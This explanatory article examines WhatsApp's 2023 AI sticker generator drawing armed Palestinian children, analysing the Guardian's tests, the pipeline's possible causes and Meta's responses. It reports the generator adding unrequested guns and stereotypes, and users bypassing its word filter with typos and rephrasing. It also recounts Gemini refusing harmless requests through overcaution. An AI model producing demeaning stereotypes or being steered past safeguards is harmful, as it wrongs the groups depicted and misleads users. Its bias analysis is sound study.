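# WhatsApp's AI sticker generator and its pictures of armed Palestinian children, 2023

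## The sticker feature and what the Guardian's tests showed

In early November 2023, the Guardian reported that WhatsApp's AI sticker generator generated images of guns when users typed words about Palestinians. A prompt along the lines of "Muslim boy Palestinian" produced four cartoon children, one of them holding what looked like an AK-47 rifle. Prompts about Israelis produced no guns, even "Israel army". Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said it was aware of the issue and was addressing it, but it has not published an explanation of the cause.

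Meta's AI stickers feature lets users make their own stickers, the small cartoon-like pictures that people send in chats much as they send emojis. People were sending billions of stickers a month across Meta's platforms, according to the company's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023). To make one, the user types a short description, called a prompt, and within seconds the app offers several pictures to choose from. The feature drew on two of Meta's models, the language model Llama 2 and a new image generator called Emu. At its Connect event on 27 September 2023, Meta announced the feature for WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and Facebook Stories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta rolls out AI experiences across its apps and devices* (2023).

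Few people could use the sticker generator at first. Before the September launch, WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's test versions, reported in *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.23.17.14* that only "a very limited group of beta testers" had access. These testers had a "Create" button in their sticker tab and could report to Meta any sticker they thought harmful. The site's *WhatsApp beta for iOS 23.20.1.70* noted that the feature had later reached some iPhone testers and some people on the ordinary release. At the September launch, Meta promised the feature to "select English-language users" over the next month. An October how-to guide from India TV (2023) says the app accepted descriptions only in English and returned four stickers for each one. In December, Geo News (2023) still described the feature as available only in English and in a limited number of countries. Meta later added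 Spanish and Indonesian, but according to heise online's *WhatsApp gets more stickers*, people could still make AI stickers only in the United States.

Most WhatsApp users who read about the armed stickers could not check the results by trying the prompts themselves. The tests could cover only English words because the feature did not yet support Arabic or Hebrew.

On 7 October, ten days after the feature was announced, Hamas led an attack on Israel from the Gaza Strip, and by the end of the month Israeli ground forces had invaded Gaza. The feature was therefore reaching its first ordinary users when many of them had reason to type "Israel" or "Palestine". By then, Instagram and Facebook users were already complaining that Meta suppressed posts supporting Palestinians.

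### The prompts and the pictures

Other outlets retold the Guardian's findings within days. *WhatsApp's AI Shows Palestinian Children With Guns And Israelis With Books*, from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, gives the fullest of these accounts, going prompt by prompt. The British newspaper Metro, in a report reposted on SACPA's website, was more careful about where each picture came from. It credited the armed boy and the result for "Palestine" to the Guardian's own searches, and the result for "Palestinian", a man with a gun, to screenshots that one WhatsApp user had shared.

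| Prompt | Stickers described | Guns | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslim boy Palestinian" (in some reports "Muslim boy Palestine") | Four children, one with an AK-47-like rifle | Yes | The Guardian's test |
| "Palestine" | A hand holding a gun | Yes | The Guardian's test |
| "Palestinian" | A man with a gun | Yes | A user's screenshots |
| "Israel" | The Israeli flag; a man dancing | No | The Guardian's report |
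| "Israeli boy" | Children smiling and playing football | No | The Guardian's report |
| "Jewish boy Israeli" | Two boys with Star of David necklaces, one standing, one reading | No | The Guardian's report |
| "Israel army" and "Israeli defence forces" | People in uniform, most of them smiling, one on a camel, one praying | No | The Guardian's report |

NDTV reported that the boy with the rifle wore a kind of hat common among Muslim men and boys. Shahid (2023), in *WhatsApp’s AI generates images of armed children for ‘Palestine’ prompts*, an article for the Pakistani site Digital Rights Monitor, described the Israeli soldiers as smiling or praying without any weapons. The army stickers had no guns in them, but Metro noted that the praying figure had swords on either side of him.

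The reports also disagree about the exact words of the most quoted prompt. NDTV and Metro give it as "Muslim boy Palestine". It is "Muslim boy Palestinian" in Arab News' *WhatsApp’s sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including ‘Palestine’* (2023), in Shahid's article, and in an agency story that ran as The Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp AI Tool Displays Stickers Of Kids With Guns* (2023). The Ukrainian technology site Mezha.Media (2023) has "Muslim Palestinian boy". The Guardian may have tried more than one of these, or someone may have tidied the wording in the retelling. The finding doesn't depend on which version is right, but an image generator can respond differently to a small change of wording, and anyone trying to repeat the test exactly would have had to guess the prompt.

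For the prompt "Palestine", NDTV and Metro describe a hand holding a gun, while Arab News describes a man carrying what seems to be an AK-47. Both descriptions could be right, because one prompt returns four stickers. Arab News may instead have confused the Guardian's own test with the user's screenshots for "Palestinian", which did show an armed man. The sources also differ on the date. Arab News places the finding on Thursday, 2 November, while *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts* (2023), a record in the OECD's incident database, lists the Guardian's article under 3 November. A story that went online late on the Thursday could carry either date, depending on the time zone.

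The same OECD record lists dozens of articles in English, Arabic, Persian and Indonesian, all from 3 to 8 November. NDTV, Metro, Arab News, Mezha.Media, Shahid and the Free Press Journal all credit the Guardian for the results they describe, so their reports do not independently confirm its findings.

### What a handful of stickers can show

The comparison used paired prompts, a common method in research on bias. Paired prompts are two prompts that differ only in the group they name. If they produce different pictures, either the group's name or chance caused the difference.

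The Guardian's most closely matched prompts were "Muslim boy Palestinian" and "Jewish boy Israeli", which each combine a religion, a nationality and the word "boy". "Palestine" and "Israel" also match well. Most headlines and summaries compared the armed child with the result for "Israeli boy", a looser match because it names no religion. The picture of the armed boy doesn't by itself show whether "Muslim" or "Palestinian" led to the rifle, but "Palestine" and "Palestinian" also produced guns, and neither contains a religious term. Testing "Muslim boy" alone would have helped separate the effects of the two words. Testing "Syrian boy" or "Ukrainian boy" would have helped show whether the generator added guns only for Palestinians or also for other peoples whom English speakers mostly read about in war news. None of the reports mentions such tests.

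The remaining explanation is chance. An image generator of this type begins from random noise, so the same prompt gives new pictures each time. One odd picture could therefore be a fluke, and repeating the prompt and counting the results would test this. None of the reports include the number of times the Guardian typed each prompt.

With so few stickers, chance alone could easily produce a difference between the two groups. The armed boy's batch had one gun in four stickers. Suppose an Israeli batch had none in four, which is an assumption because the reports don't describe four separate pictures for every Israeli prompt. If the group named in the prompt made no difference, and exactly one of the eight stickers was going to show a gun, that sticker would be in the Palestinian batch half the time.

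Now suppose that someone had typed each prompt five times and found the same proportion of guns: five armed stickers in 20 on the Palestinian side, none in 20 on the Israeli side. If five guns fall at random among 40 stickers, the chance that all five land on the Palestinian side is

20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 ≈ 0.024,

or about one in 42. This is Fisher's exact test in its one-sided form, which counts only results that lean towards guns for Palestinians. With three rounds of each prompt instead of five, the figure would be 0.11, and with four rounds 0.051, just short of the 0.05 that researchers customarily ask for. The share of armed stickers is one in four throughout. Only the amount of evidence changes, and the extra evidence would have cost a tester a few minutes.

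The calculation treats every sticker as independent, which may overstate the evidence for a difference. Four stickers from one prompt could share a cause, for instance if a language model rewrites the prompt once before any images are generated and adds a gun. If the five armed stickers had all come from two of the five rounds, the fairer comparison would be two rounds in five against none in five, a result that chance alone would produce about 22% of the time. A careful tester would have recorded which stickers came from the same round.

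The Guardian had more than one pair of prompts to compare. Counting each prompt as a single trial, all three Palestinian prompts produced a gun and none of the five Israeli prompts did. If three guns were assigned to the eight prompts at random, this pattern would occur one time in 56. Excluding the user's screenshots leaves two Palestinian prompts, both from the newspaper's own tests, and the chance becomes one in 21. These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because nobody picked the prompts at random, and a newspaper has little reason to print a list of Palestinian prompts that gave harmless pictures.

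The army prompts are stronger evidence than their number suggests. A cartoonist is much more likely to add a rifle to a drawing of a soldier than to a drawing of a boy. If the generator had linked the whole region with war, or had put guns in a small share of all its pictures, "Israel army" would have been the prompt most likely to produce one. The Guardian's finding held even though this comparison was tilted against it. But the comparison doesn't show which side was unusual. The generator may have added guns to pictures of Palestinians, something in the system may have kept guns out of pictures of soldiers, or both. A test of a Palestinian or other non-Israeli armed force would have helped to separate these explanations, but none was reported.

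NDTV and Metro both reported that the prompts gave the same results for a number of users. Mezha.Media reported that results differed between users, although all three Palestinian prompts produced weapons in some form. Both accounts can be true if the drawings varied but guns kept appearing, as one would roughly expect from a random generator with a strong association between a word and an object. Each additional user provides another sample of the generator's output. Getting the same result from several users also makes it unlikely that the problem lay in one person's account or that one person doctored a screenshot. The reports don't give the number of users or how many of them got no gun.

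A later test of the same feature shows more clearly why repeating a prompt is useful. Jewish Insider's *WhatsApp’s AI-powered sticker generator advances antisemitic stereotypes* (2024) describes entering the single word "Jew" repeatedly. The skin colour and clothes of the man in the sticker changed each time, but he always held a dollar sign. "Christian" and "Muslim" produced no negative stereotypes. The prompts differed only in the group named, and the repeats showed which details the generator varied and which it kept. Jewish Insider gave no count either, but a dollar sign in every version is hard to attribute to chance.

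The Guardian's evidence does not establish how often the feature drew armed Palestinians. At least part of it came from a user who had saved a screenshot after seeing a gun. Someone who typed "Palestinian" and got four smiling people had no reason to contact a newspaper, and nobody outside Meta knows how many such people there were. If the newspaper saw the screenshots before running its own searches, they would also have led it to the words most likely to produce a gun. Those searches are better evidence than the screenshots, because whoever ran them did not know what would come back, but they can establish only that the feature drew armed Palestinians for ordinary users who asked for nothing violent. The figure of one armed child in four comes from a single batch, so the true chance that a sticker of a Palestinian boy showed a rifle could be well above or below 25%.

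Repeating the prompts today would not show how often the 2023 version produced stickers with guns, because the technology has reportedly changed. In August 2024 Jewish Insider described AI stickers as a product of Llama 3, the successor to the language model in the original feature. In July 2026 Meta brought a newer image generator, Muse Image, to WhatsApp and Instagram, according to The News International's *Meta brings AI image generator to Instagram, WhatsApp* (2026). Any records that could show how often the 2023 stickers included guns would be Meta's own.

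## How the generator turns words into pictures, and where a gun could come in

Meta never published the cause of the armed stickers, so the causes discussed here are only possibilities. The best guide to how the feature may have worked is *Text-to-Sticker* (Sinha, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a paper that Meta researchers released in November, the same month as the Guardian's article. It describes a system that turns a typed prompt into a cartoon sticker.

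It is fairly safe to infer from the shared parts and the dates that WhatsApp ran the system in the paper, though nobody at Meta has said it ran this exact one. Both the paper's system and the feature in Meta's launch post join a language model to Emu. The language model in the post is Llama 2, while the paper describes a small LLaMA with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and doesn't call it Llama 2.

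In the paper's system, a language model may first rewrite the prompt. Text encoders then convert the words into numbers, and a diffusion model uses those numbers to generate the picture. A final component makes the background transparent but does not determine what the sticker depicts.

### The prompt enhancer

Sinha and colleagues added the rewriting step, an optional prompt enhancer, to make the stickers more varied, because users' prompts can be as short and abstract as "love". The enhancer gives the LLaMA model several examples of rewritten prompts, and the model rewrites the user's prompt in the same way. One rewrite of "love" was "a wide-eyed puppy holding a heart", which added a puppy the user hadn't mentioned. Human judges found the scenes more diverse with the enhancer in 67% of comparisons and less diverse in 19%.

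"Palestine" is a prompt of the same sort. It names a place but no person, object or action, so some part of the system has to supply the scene. The enhancer could hypothetically rewrite it as "a girl under an olive tree" or "a man holding a rifle". If it produced the second, the diffusion model would draw a rifle because the rewritten prompt included one. "Muslim boy Palestinian" specifies a person, but not what he is doing or holding.

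The enhancer could also help explain the unarmed Israeli soldiers. One was on a camel and another was praying, though the prompt mentioned neither. A rewrite such as "a smiling soldier riding a camel" (again hypothetical) would account for the camel and the missing gun. But a safety filter could also have kept the guns out, and the diffusion model can add a camel even when the prompt isn't rewritten.

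Other language models fill in details differently for Palestinian and Israeli characters. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) gave five models a short description of a Palestinian or an Israeli with blanks for details such as age, job, social class and looks. They collected 3,200 completed profiles, some from prompts that mentioned the war in Gaza and some from prompts that didn't. The most common job for Palestinian children was some kind of vendor, while Israeli children were mostly students. Llama 3.3, a later model from Meta, made every Palestinian child lower-class and every Israeli child middle-class. The template required a job even for a child, which pushed the models towards child labour, but this requirement applied equally to both groups.

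Aizaz and Nguyen found that when the prompt mentioned the war, Llama 3.3 made nearly all the Palestinians female and nearly all the Israelis male. They interpret this as a sign that the model associates Palestinians with vulnerable civilians and Israelis with combat. An enhancer with that association would be more likely to arm Israelis than Palestinians.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, used prompts closer to what WhatsApp users typed. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities and specified little else. War often appeared in the Palestinian stories and was far less visible in the Israeli ones. Yet the word "gun" never appeared in the Palestinian stories, whose characters tended to plant olive trees and organise festivals. In one story that did have rifles, Israeli soldiers carried them. So a language model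 can add the conflict to a Palestinian story without being asked and still leave the Palestinians unarmed. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that OpenAI's filtering and safety training made the stories milder. A 1.4-billion-parameter model from 2023 may have had less of both.

Older models had much cruder associations. For *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete analogies about six religious groups, running each analogy 100 times. GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time, and it matched no other group with a single stereotyped noun as often. It matched "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time, an association similar to the dollar signs that Jewish Insider later got in Meta's stickers.

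Meta could test the enhancer by running the same prompts many times with it switched on and then off, and counting the guns. It could also read the enhancer's rewritten prompts. WhatsApp users could have tried a rougher test in 2023 with a prompt that left little to fill in, such as "Palestinian boy reading a book under a tree". If the guns disappeared, the enhancer might have been adding them, but so might the diffusion model, because a detailed prompt also leaves it less room to add things.

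### The text encoders and Emu

The prompt, rewritten or not, next goes through two text encoders. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from captioned images to give similar numbers to pictures and words that belong together. Flan-T5, from Google, learned from text alone. The diffusion model uses the output of both to generate the image. Sinha and colleagues left the encoders unchanged during sticker training, so any association the encoders had already learned would have reached the sticker generator intact.

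CLIP has learned at least one association close to the one between Palestinians and guns. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) audited four versions of CLIP with FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs of faces balanced by race and gender. Nothing in the photographs suggests violence, but when the researchers searched them for "terrorist", CLIP mostly returned Middle Eastern men. They found the same stereotypes in a large dataset used to train CLIP models. The sticker prompts went in the opposite direction, from the name of a people to a picture of a weapon, and FairFace has no separate category for Palestinians.

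Outsiders can still examine this part of the system, because OpenAI released CLIP to the public. A tester could measure how well cartoons of a boy with a rifle and the same boy with a football each match "Palestinian boy", "Israeli boy" and "Syrian boy". A closer match between "Palestinian boy" and the rifle would show an association in the encoder. It wouldn't prove that the encoder caused the guns, because the diffusion model learns separately what to draw for a given set of numbers.

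That learning works through noise. During training, a computer adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the diffusion model has to predict the noise that was added. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²,

where ε is the added noise, x_t the noisy picture, c the encoded caption, t the noise level and ε_θ the model's prediction. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes what it predicts, step by step. The formula rewards whatever fits the training pictures, fair or not. If one in ten pictures captioned "Palestinian" showed a rifle, a model that fitted them well would draw a rifle about one time in ten. Many generators also have a guidance setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, and a high setting can make a typical feature more common in the output than it was in the data.

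The sticker generator began as the smallest version of Emu, which makes pictures 256 pixels square. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, pre-trained that model on 1.1 billion images with accompanying text from an internal Meta collection. They have not said how many of the images show Palestinians, or in what settings. Images with the word "Palestinian" in their English captions may well be disproportionately news photographs of conflict. Alsudais (2025) notes in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* that the "Iraqi" category of ImageNet, which researchers long used to train image models, similarly contained many war pictures. Meta announced Emu before 7 October, so any conflict photographs of Palestinians in the training data would have had to come from earlier fighting, unless Meta retrained the model within weeks.

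After pre-training, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Emu on 2,000 very attractive images, which specialists picked for qualities such as composition, lighting and colour. The filter they describe for offensive content was part of choosing this small set. They also report that the model keeps most of its earlier knowledge after fine-tuning, which would presumably include any association between Palestinians and guns.

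Meta could check this in two ways that nobody else can. It could give the Guardian's prompts to a version of Emu that has had none of the sticker training. It could also search the 1.1 billion captions for "Palestinian" and "Israeli" and compare how many of the matching pictures contain weapons.

### Fine-tuning on stickers

Emu on its own made poor stickers. Even with carefully worded instructions, its pictures matched the prompt only 76% of the time, and it kept drawing similar figures in similar poses. Sinha and colleagues therefore used hashtags such as #stickers and #cartoon to gather 21 million sticker-like images and their accompanying text. They trained Emu on these for 300,000 steps of 2,240 examples each. The model saw each image about 32 times on average, which gave it ample exposure to whatever people draw in stickers they tag "Palestine".

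Two filters were applied to this collection, and both could have changed how it depicted Palestinians. One removed images in which writing covered at least 8% of the area. It may have removed political stickers made of slogans while keeping those made of pictures, including armed figures. The other removed image-text pairs with a low CLIP score, which measures how well CLIP matches a picture to its text. If CLIP associated Palestinians with weapons, a drawing of a gunman captioned "Palestine" would score higher than a drawing of a Palestinian baker, and the filter would be more likely to remove the baker. Counting the armed figures before and after each filter would show whether the filters had these effects.

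The hashtag collection varied in style and quality, so the researchers had the model generate stickers and asked human raters to pass or fail them on visual quality and how well they matched the prompt. Some prompts combined 36 emotions with animals and with people such as "boy", "teen", "baker" and "lawyer". Others described actions, or scenes generated by a LLaMA model. None of the listed categories refers to nationality or religion, so the raters may never have seen a sticker of a Palestinian or had the chance to reject an armed one.

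Designers separately picked 4,235 stickers for features such as colour, linework and shading. Training the model on the raters' choices and then on the designers' improved its style but made it follow prompts less well. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by using the two sets at different noise levels.

The model works through 1,000 noise levels. At the noisiest, the picture is almost pure static, and the model can settle only its broad content, such as who is there and what they are doing. Outlines and shading come later. The researchers used the raters' stickers to train the noisiest 100 levels and the designers' stickers to train the other 900. When they used the raters' stickers for only the noisiest 50 levels, the match with the prompt fell from 76% to 70% in that experiment, which supports the idea that content forms very early.

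A rifle in a boy's hands is part of the picture's content, so it would probably take shape within those first 100 levels. The 900 levels trained on the designers' choices would then mostly tidy the drawing, leaving a neat cartoon rifle. The raters' stickers did train the first 100 levels, but they apparently contained nothing about Palestinians. This last round of training was also short, with 1.28 million examples (5,000 steps of 256), about a five-hundredth as many as the hashtag round. The model could easily have kept an association it had learned earlier.

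The researchers compared versions of the model by giving each the same prompt and the same starting noise. Doing this with "Muslim boy Palestinian" would show whether the gun appeared in the original Emu's pictures or only after the model was trained on the hashtag pictures.

### What Meta's researchers measured

Sinha and colleagues tested visual quality on 750 prompts, generating two stickers for each. Raters checked nine features, including colour, sharpness, centring and faces. To test how well stickers matched their prompts, the researchers wrote 300 difficult prompts, 100 about emotions and 200 about actions, and generated ten stickers for each. Three raters judged every sticker on its subject, number of figures, emotion, action and body parts. The final model's stickers passed 74.3% of the time on quality and 88.3% of the time on matching the prompt. The researchers measured style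 and diversity automatically.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports any measure of stereotyping. A sticker of an armed child could have scored well on every measure they do report. A well-drawn boy with a rifle has the right subject and number of figures for "Muslim boy Palestinian", and could have the right number of fingers. The diversity score might have improved, because it rises when two stickers from one prompt look different, as an armed boy and an unarmed one do. Dai and colleagues also had people judge Emu on visual appeal and faithfulness to the text.

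### Stereotypes in other image generators

Tests that compare nationalities find large differences, mostly in clothing and setting rather than weapons. The most useful one here is by Alsudais, because it examines the image generator, the rewriting of prompts and the CLIP score separately. He used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate pictures of people of 206 nationalities cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. Of the 2,060 pictures, 28.4% showed traditional dress, but the share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa, the highest of any region. Some of the joggers and soccer players wore clothes unsuited to the activity. He generated only one picture for each combination of model, nationality and activity, but when he repeated a prompt naming one country ten times, nine of the pictures showed much the same result.

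DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts much as Meta's enhancer does, and OpenAI lets developers read the rewrites. When Alsudais asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, the rewrite described them in "traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewrites behind pictures with traditional dress and in 16.6% of the others. Rewriting is unlikely to be the only cause of the traditional dress, since about half of the pictures showing it came from rewrites without the word, but some of those rewrites may have asked for such clothes in other terms. One described soccer players dressed for the sport while "reflecting their cultural context".

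CLIP also gave higher scores to pictures with traditional dress. With short prompts that named the country, the gap was about half a standard deviation. It shrank to 0.22 standard deviations when Alsudais removed the country's name, so the name explained much of the preference. A CLIP filter like the one Meta used on its hashtag pictures could therefore favour stereotyped images of a nationality, but it is unknown whether this extends to images with guns.

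Other generators show the same pattern. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) reports that pictures of Eastern and Western countries differed by more than one standard deviation for Midjourney, NanoBanana and GPT-Image-1. For example, Egyptian women appeared in traditional settings and British women in modern ones. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) found that Stable Diffusion makes people of the same race look alike. Their main example is Middle Eastern people.

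But a generator can depict this conflict without showing gunmen. *Visualizing conflict* (Theodosiou, Papa and Markou, 2026) examined 28 pictures of the Israel-Hamas war from two generators, DALL-E and DeepAI. The pictures focused on ruins, mothers and children, and left out the main political actors. The researchers attribute this to humanitarian photographs in the training data and to limits on depicting identifiable political figures. If they are right, whether a generator draws a child in the rubble or a child with a rifle depends heavily on which photographs the company collected and what it blocked. Meta has not published those details for Emu.

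## Meta's response and what is known about the fix

### The October warning

Journalists had asked Meta about armed children in its AI stickers a month before the Guardian's report. In the first week of October 2023, users of the new feature shared their strangest results on X. Vice's *Meta’s Deranged AI-Generated Stickers Include Waluigi with a Gun, Child Soldiers* describes child soldiers, armed cartoon characters and a naked politician. The best-known examples came from Pier-Olivier Desbiens, a Montreal artist, who had explicitly asked for most of these images. One of his prompts was a direct request for a child soldier, according to The Independent's *Facebook’s new AI sticker tool generates ‘completely unhinged’ images*.

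The Guardian's prompts a month later didn't mention weapons, so the two episodes are not quite the same problem. But some early users of the feature also got violence or stereotypes they hadn't asked for.

In *Some Concerns about Meta's New 'AI Experiences'*, the Australian internet researcher Tama Leaver describes tests he ran on Instagram on 30 September, three days after the launch. When he explicitly requested an armed child, he got only a warning that his description might not follow Meta's Community Guidelines. When he named a different weapon, he got stickers in which several of the children held guns. Entering only the name of a type of gun also produced pictures that looked like armed children, though some may have been cartoon adults with childlike proportions.

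The filter apparently checked prompts for particular words or combinations of words, and "Muslim boy Palestinian" contained nothing for it to block. If the finished pictures were also checked for children with guns, that check missed these. Leaver's tests came a week before the Hamas attack, so the generator was drawing armed children before the war began.

Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Stickers Are Already Causing Trouble* reports similar gaps in the filter. A prompt about an attack on a school returned a picture of several children holding guns, but the filter blocked a longer, more explicit version. An October article from The Verge, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, reported that users got past the blocked words with typos and descriptions. Sometimes the name of a well-known place was enough to produce a problematic picture.

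Hyperallergic's *Meta's AI Sticker Generator Proves We Can't Be Trusted* is the closest precedent for the Guardian's finding. Staff at the art magazine typed prompts about crime, child labour and trafficking without naming any race. The child labour prompt produced a Black girl surrounded by cotton plants, and the trafficking prompt produced only people of colour. Hyperallergic gave no count of repeated attempts, so these results have the same weakness as the Guardian's. The magazine asked Meta about racial bias, but its article records no answer to that question.

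Meta answered the general questions about the stickers. It told Vice and Hyperallergic that "the models could return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs" and that it would keep improving the features as people shared feedback. Meta spokesman Andy Stone gave VentureBeat the same two sentences, according to an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI image creators further complicate online content moderation and copyright*. The sentences came from *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023), Meta's post accompanying the launch.

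### What Meta said in November

The Verge's *WhatsApp's sticker AI is adding guns to prompts for Palestinian children* (2023) relates that, according to an unnamed source who spoke to the Guardian, some of Meta's workers had flagged and escalated the problem with prompts about the war by the time the Guardian published its article. The retellings don't give the number of workers or the date of their first report. Meta may have been in the middle of a repair if they reported the problem only days earlier, but a report in early October would mean the company left the feature running for weeks with a known fault.

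Kevin McAlister, a Meta spokesman, told the Guardian that the company was aware of the issue and addressing it. The rest of his statement, as Arab News quotes it, repeated the two sentences from the launch post after the words "As we said when we launched the feature". He emailed The Verge a similar reply.

The only new part of Meta's reply was that it was aware of the issue and addressing it. Meta wrote the other sentences before the launch, so they can't explain why the stickers showed guns. In the same post, Meta had warned that its models might "exacerbate stereotypes" learned from training data, which describes the sticker of the armed boy much better than "inaccurate" does. McAlister's quoted replies don't include that warning.

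Meta apologised for an Instagram translation error that inserted the word "terrorist" into some Palestinian users' profiles. Some readers mistakenly believed that this apology was for the stickers and that Meta had called them a "glitch". Arab News distinguishes between the two incidents. In 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*, the quoted apology refers only to "inappropriate Arabic translations". But the OECD record lists a headline from the Indian newspaper Daily News and Analysis in which WhatsApp apologises for a sticker "glitch". The Siasat Daily's *WhatsApp AI tool shows kids with guns when prompted with ‘Palestine’* mentions the apology directly beneath its headline about the stickers.

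The mix-up matters because Meta apologized for the translation error and said it had fixed the problem, while McAlister's quoted statements about the stickers don't include an apology or a claim that the fix was finished.

### Whether anything changed

There is no documented fix. The Verge published its article after the Guardian's and quoted McAlister's promise, but did not report any new test of the prompts. The other outlets whose accounts of the tests appear above also did not report checking later whether the stickers still showed guns.

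The only hint of a fix is a comment in the OECD record about an article in The Messenger, an American news site. An AI system wrote the comment to explain why the article counted as an incident, and said that the issue had been flagged and "possibly fixed later". The comment doesn't identify anyone who saw the change, and "possibly" could be based only on Meta's promise.

A useful retest would have needed more than one try. Suppose that a quarter of the stickers for "Muslim boy Palestinian" had guns, as in the Guardian's batch, and that each sticker was independent of the others. A user who typed the prompt once after the article and got four unarmed children would have learned little, because that happens

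0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32,

or about a third of the time, even if Meta had changed nothing. Three clean batches in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Showing that the gun had become rare takes far more stickers. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 had a gun, a tester would need about 300 without a single one, or 75 batches.

Meta could have done this easily. It said at launch that it might use what people typed into the sticker tool to improve its models, so it may have had real prompts to test. It has published no counts from before or after November 2023.

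### Possible repairs and how they fail

Meta's own documents describe most of the fixes it could have tried. Meta's *AI systems that generate images* (2023), a short public description known as a system card, says that one check analyses the words of the prompt and that others may follow once the model has made the picture. *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a longer Meta guide from September 2023, also describes changing the prompt before it reaches the model and fine-tuning the model itself. Other companies used similar methods. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for example, lists refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers that check prompts.

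Blocking words is the quickest fix. Meta could add "Palestinian" to the list of words that trigger a warning, which would stop the pictures of the armed boy within hours. It would also stop harmless stickers of Palestinian boys, such as one with a kite or a birthday cake. The block would replace a demeaning picture with none, while users could still make stickers of Israeli children. It would still pass a retest that only counted guns. A narrower block, on "Palestinian" together with "boy", would not affect the prompt "Palestine", which produced a hand holding a gun, and users had already shown in October that a typo easily gets around a word list.

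**Screening finished images** avoids this problem, because a classifier can look for a child with a gun whatever the user typed. It will miss some, since a rifle in a small cartoon may be only a few dark lines. If a quarter of the stickers generated for a prompt showed an armed child and the classifier caught 90% of those, about one request in ten would still return at least one, compared with about two in three without the classifier.

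Deciding what to forbid is harder. Meta allowed guns in stickers, and Leaver got heavily armed pandas. A rule against armed children would have removed the boy with the rifle but not the man with a gun that a user got for "Palestinian". On its own, that picture is no worse than any other cartoon of a gunman. A filter that judges one picture at a time can't detect the unfairness, which appears only when someone compares many pictures for "Palestinian" with many for "Israeli". Banning every gun would treat both groups alike, but it would also block the pandas and do nothing about stereotypes that don't involve weapons.

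In its guide, Meta recommends rewriting prompts to counter stereotypes. Its example is a model that draws only women for "nurse". The system can add "male" to some requests and "female" to others, so that users see both. This works for nurses because the missing variety is easy to name. A Palestinian boy could be doing almost anything, so somebody has to decide what to add. If the system always gave him a book or a football, he would match the Israeli boys in the Guardian's test, but Meta would have replaced one stock image with another. Meta also warns that later changes to the model can undo the effect of a rewrite.

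Google's Gemini became the standard example of overcorrection in February 2024. Users who asked its image generator for German soldiers of the Second World War got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where that made no sense. The system had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Many commentators blamed hidden additions to users' prompts, though Google described the cause more broadly as tuning. A similar instruction in the sticker tool, such as one to show every Palestinian as cheerful and unarmed, would produce the wrong image for someone who wanted a sticker about the war.

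**Retraining** would most directly address the likely source of the problem. Meta could fine-tune the image model on varied stickers of Palestinians, or rebalance the much larger datasets it was first trained on. According to the guide, people had already rated generated images for safety and "potential bias", and Meta had used their ratings in fine-tuning. The guide gives no results and doesn't list the groups that the raters considered.

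This repair is slow and depends on somebody noticing each stereotype. In ITPro Today's *Meta's Clegg Working to Prevent 'Inappropriate' Replies from New AI Chatbots*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the company couldn't guarantee that its new chatbots would never produce something inappropriate, "but we can keep retraining it". In its statements on the stickers, Meta likewise relied on feedback from users. But the tool took only English prompts and had reached few countries, so most Palestinians had no way to send that feedback.

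Meta may have used one of these methods, several together, or none. A user could have told some of them apart, because a blocked word brings up a warning, while a rewritten prompt or a retrained model returns different pictures without a warning.

### The same kind of failure in 2024

Meta's image tools went on producing stereotypes. In *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man* (April 2024), Sato described dozens of attempts on Instagram to get a picture of an Asian person with a white friend or spouse. The generator nearly always drew two Asian people. It also gave South Asian women unrequested details resembling a bindi and a sari. These were ordinary AI images, not stickers, but the added clothing is the same sort of fault as the added rifle, because in both cases the generator filled in a detail from the group's name.

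In August 2024, Jewish Insider reported that every sticker generated for "Jew" contained a dollar sign. The same test produced harmless stickers for "Muslim", but these don't show whether Meta had fixed the fault of 2023. None of the 2023 reports gives a result for "Muslim" alone to compare them with, and Jewish Insider didn't report trying "Palestinian".

A Meta spokesperson went further than McAlister had, apologising for the error and telling Jewish Insider that the company had fixed it immediately after discovering it. The spokesperson also repeated that any generative AI system may give inaccurate or inappropriate responses. Meta again did not explain what caused the error or how it was fixed, so the fix could have been a blocked word or a retrained model. Jewish Insider did not report retesting the generator itself.

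Grant Silow, an investor in AI companies, told Jewish Insider that he wondered where in Llama 3 the failure occurred. Llama 3 was by then the language model behind the feature, but the image model could equally have added the dollar sign.

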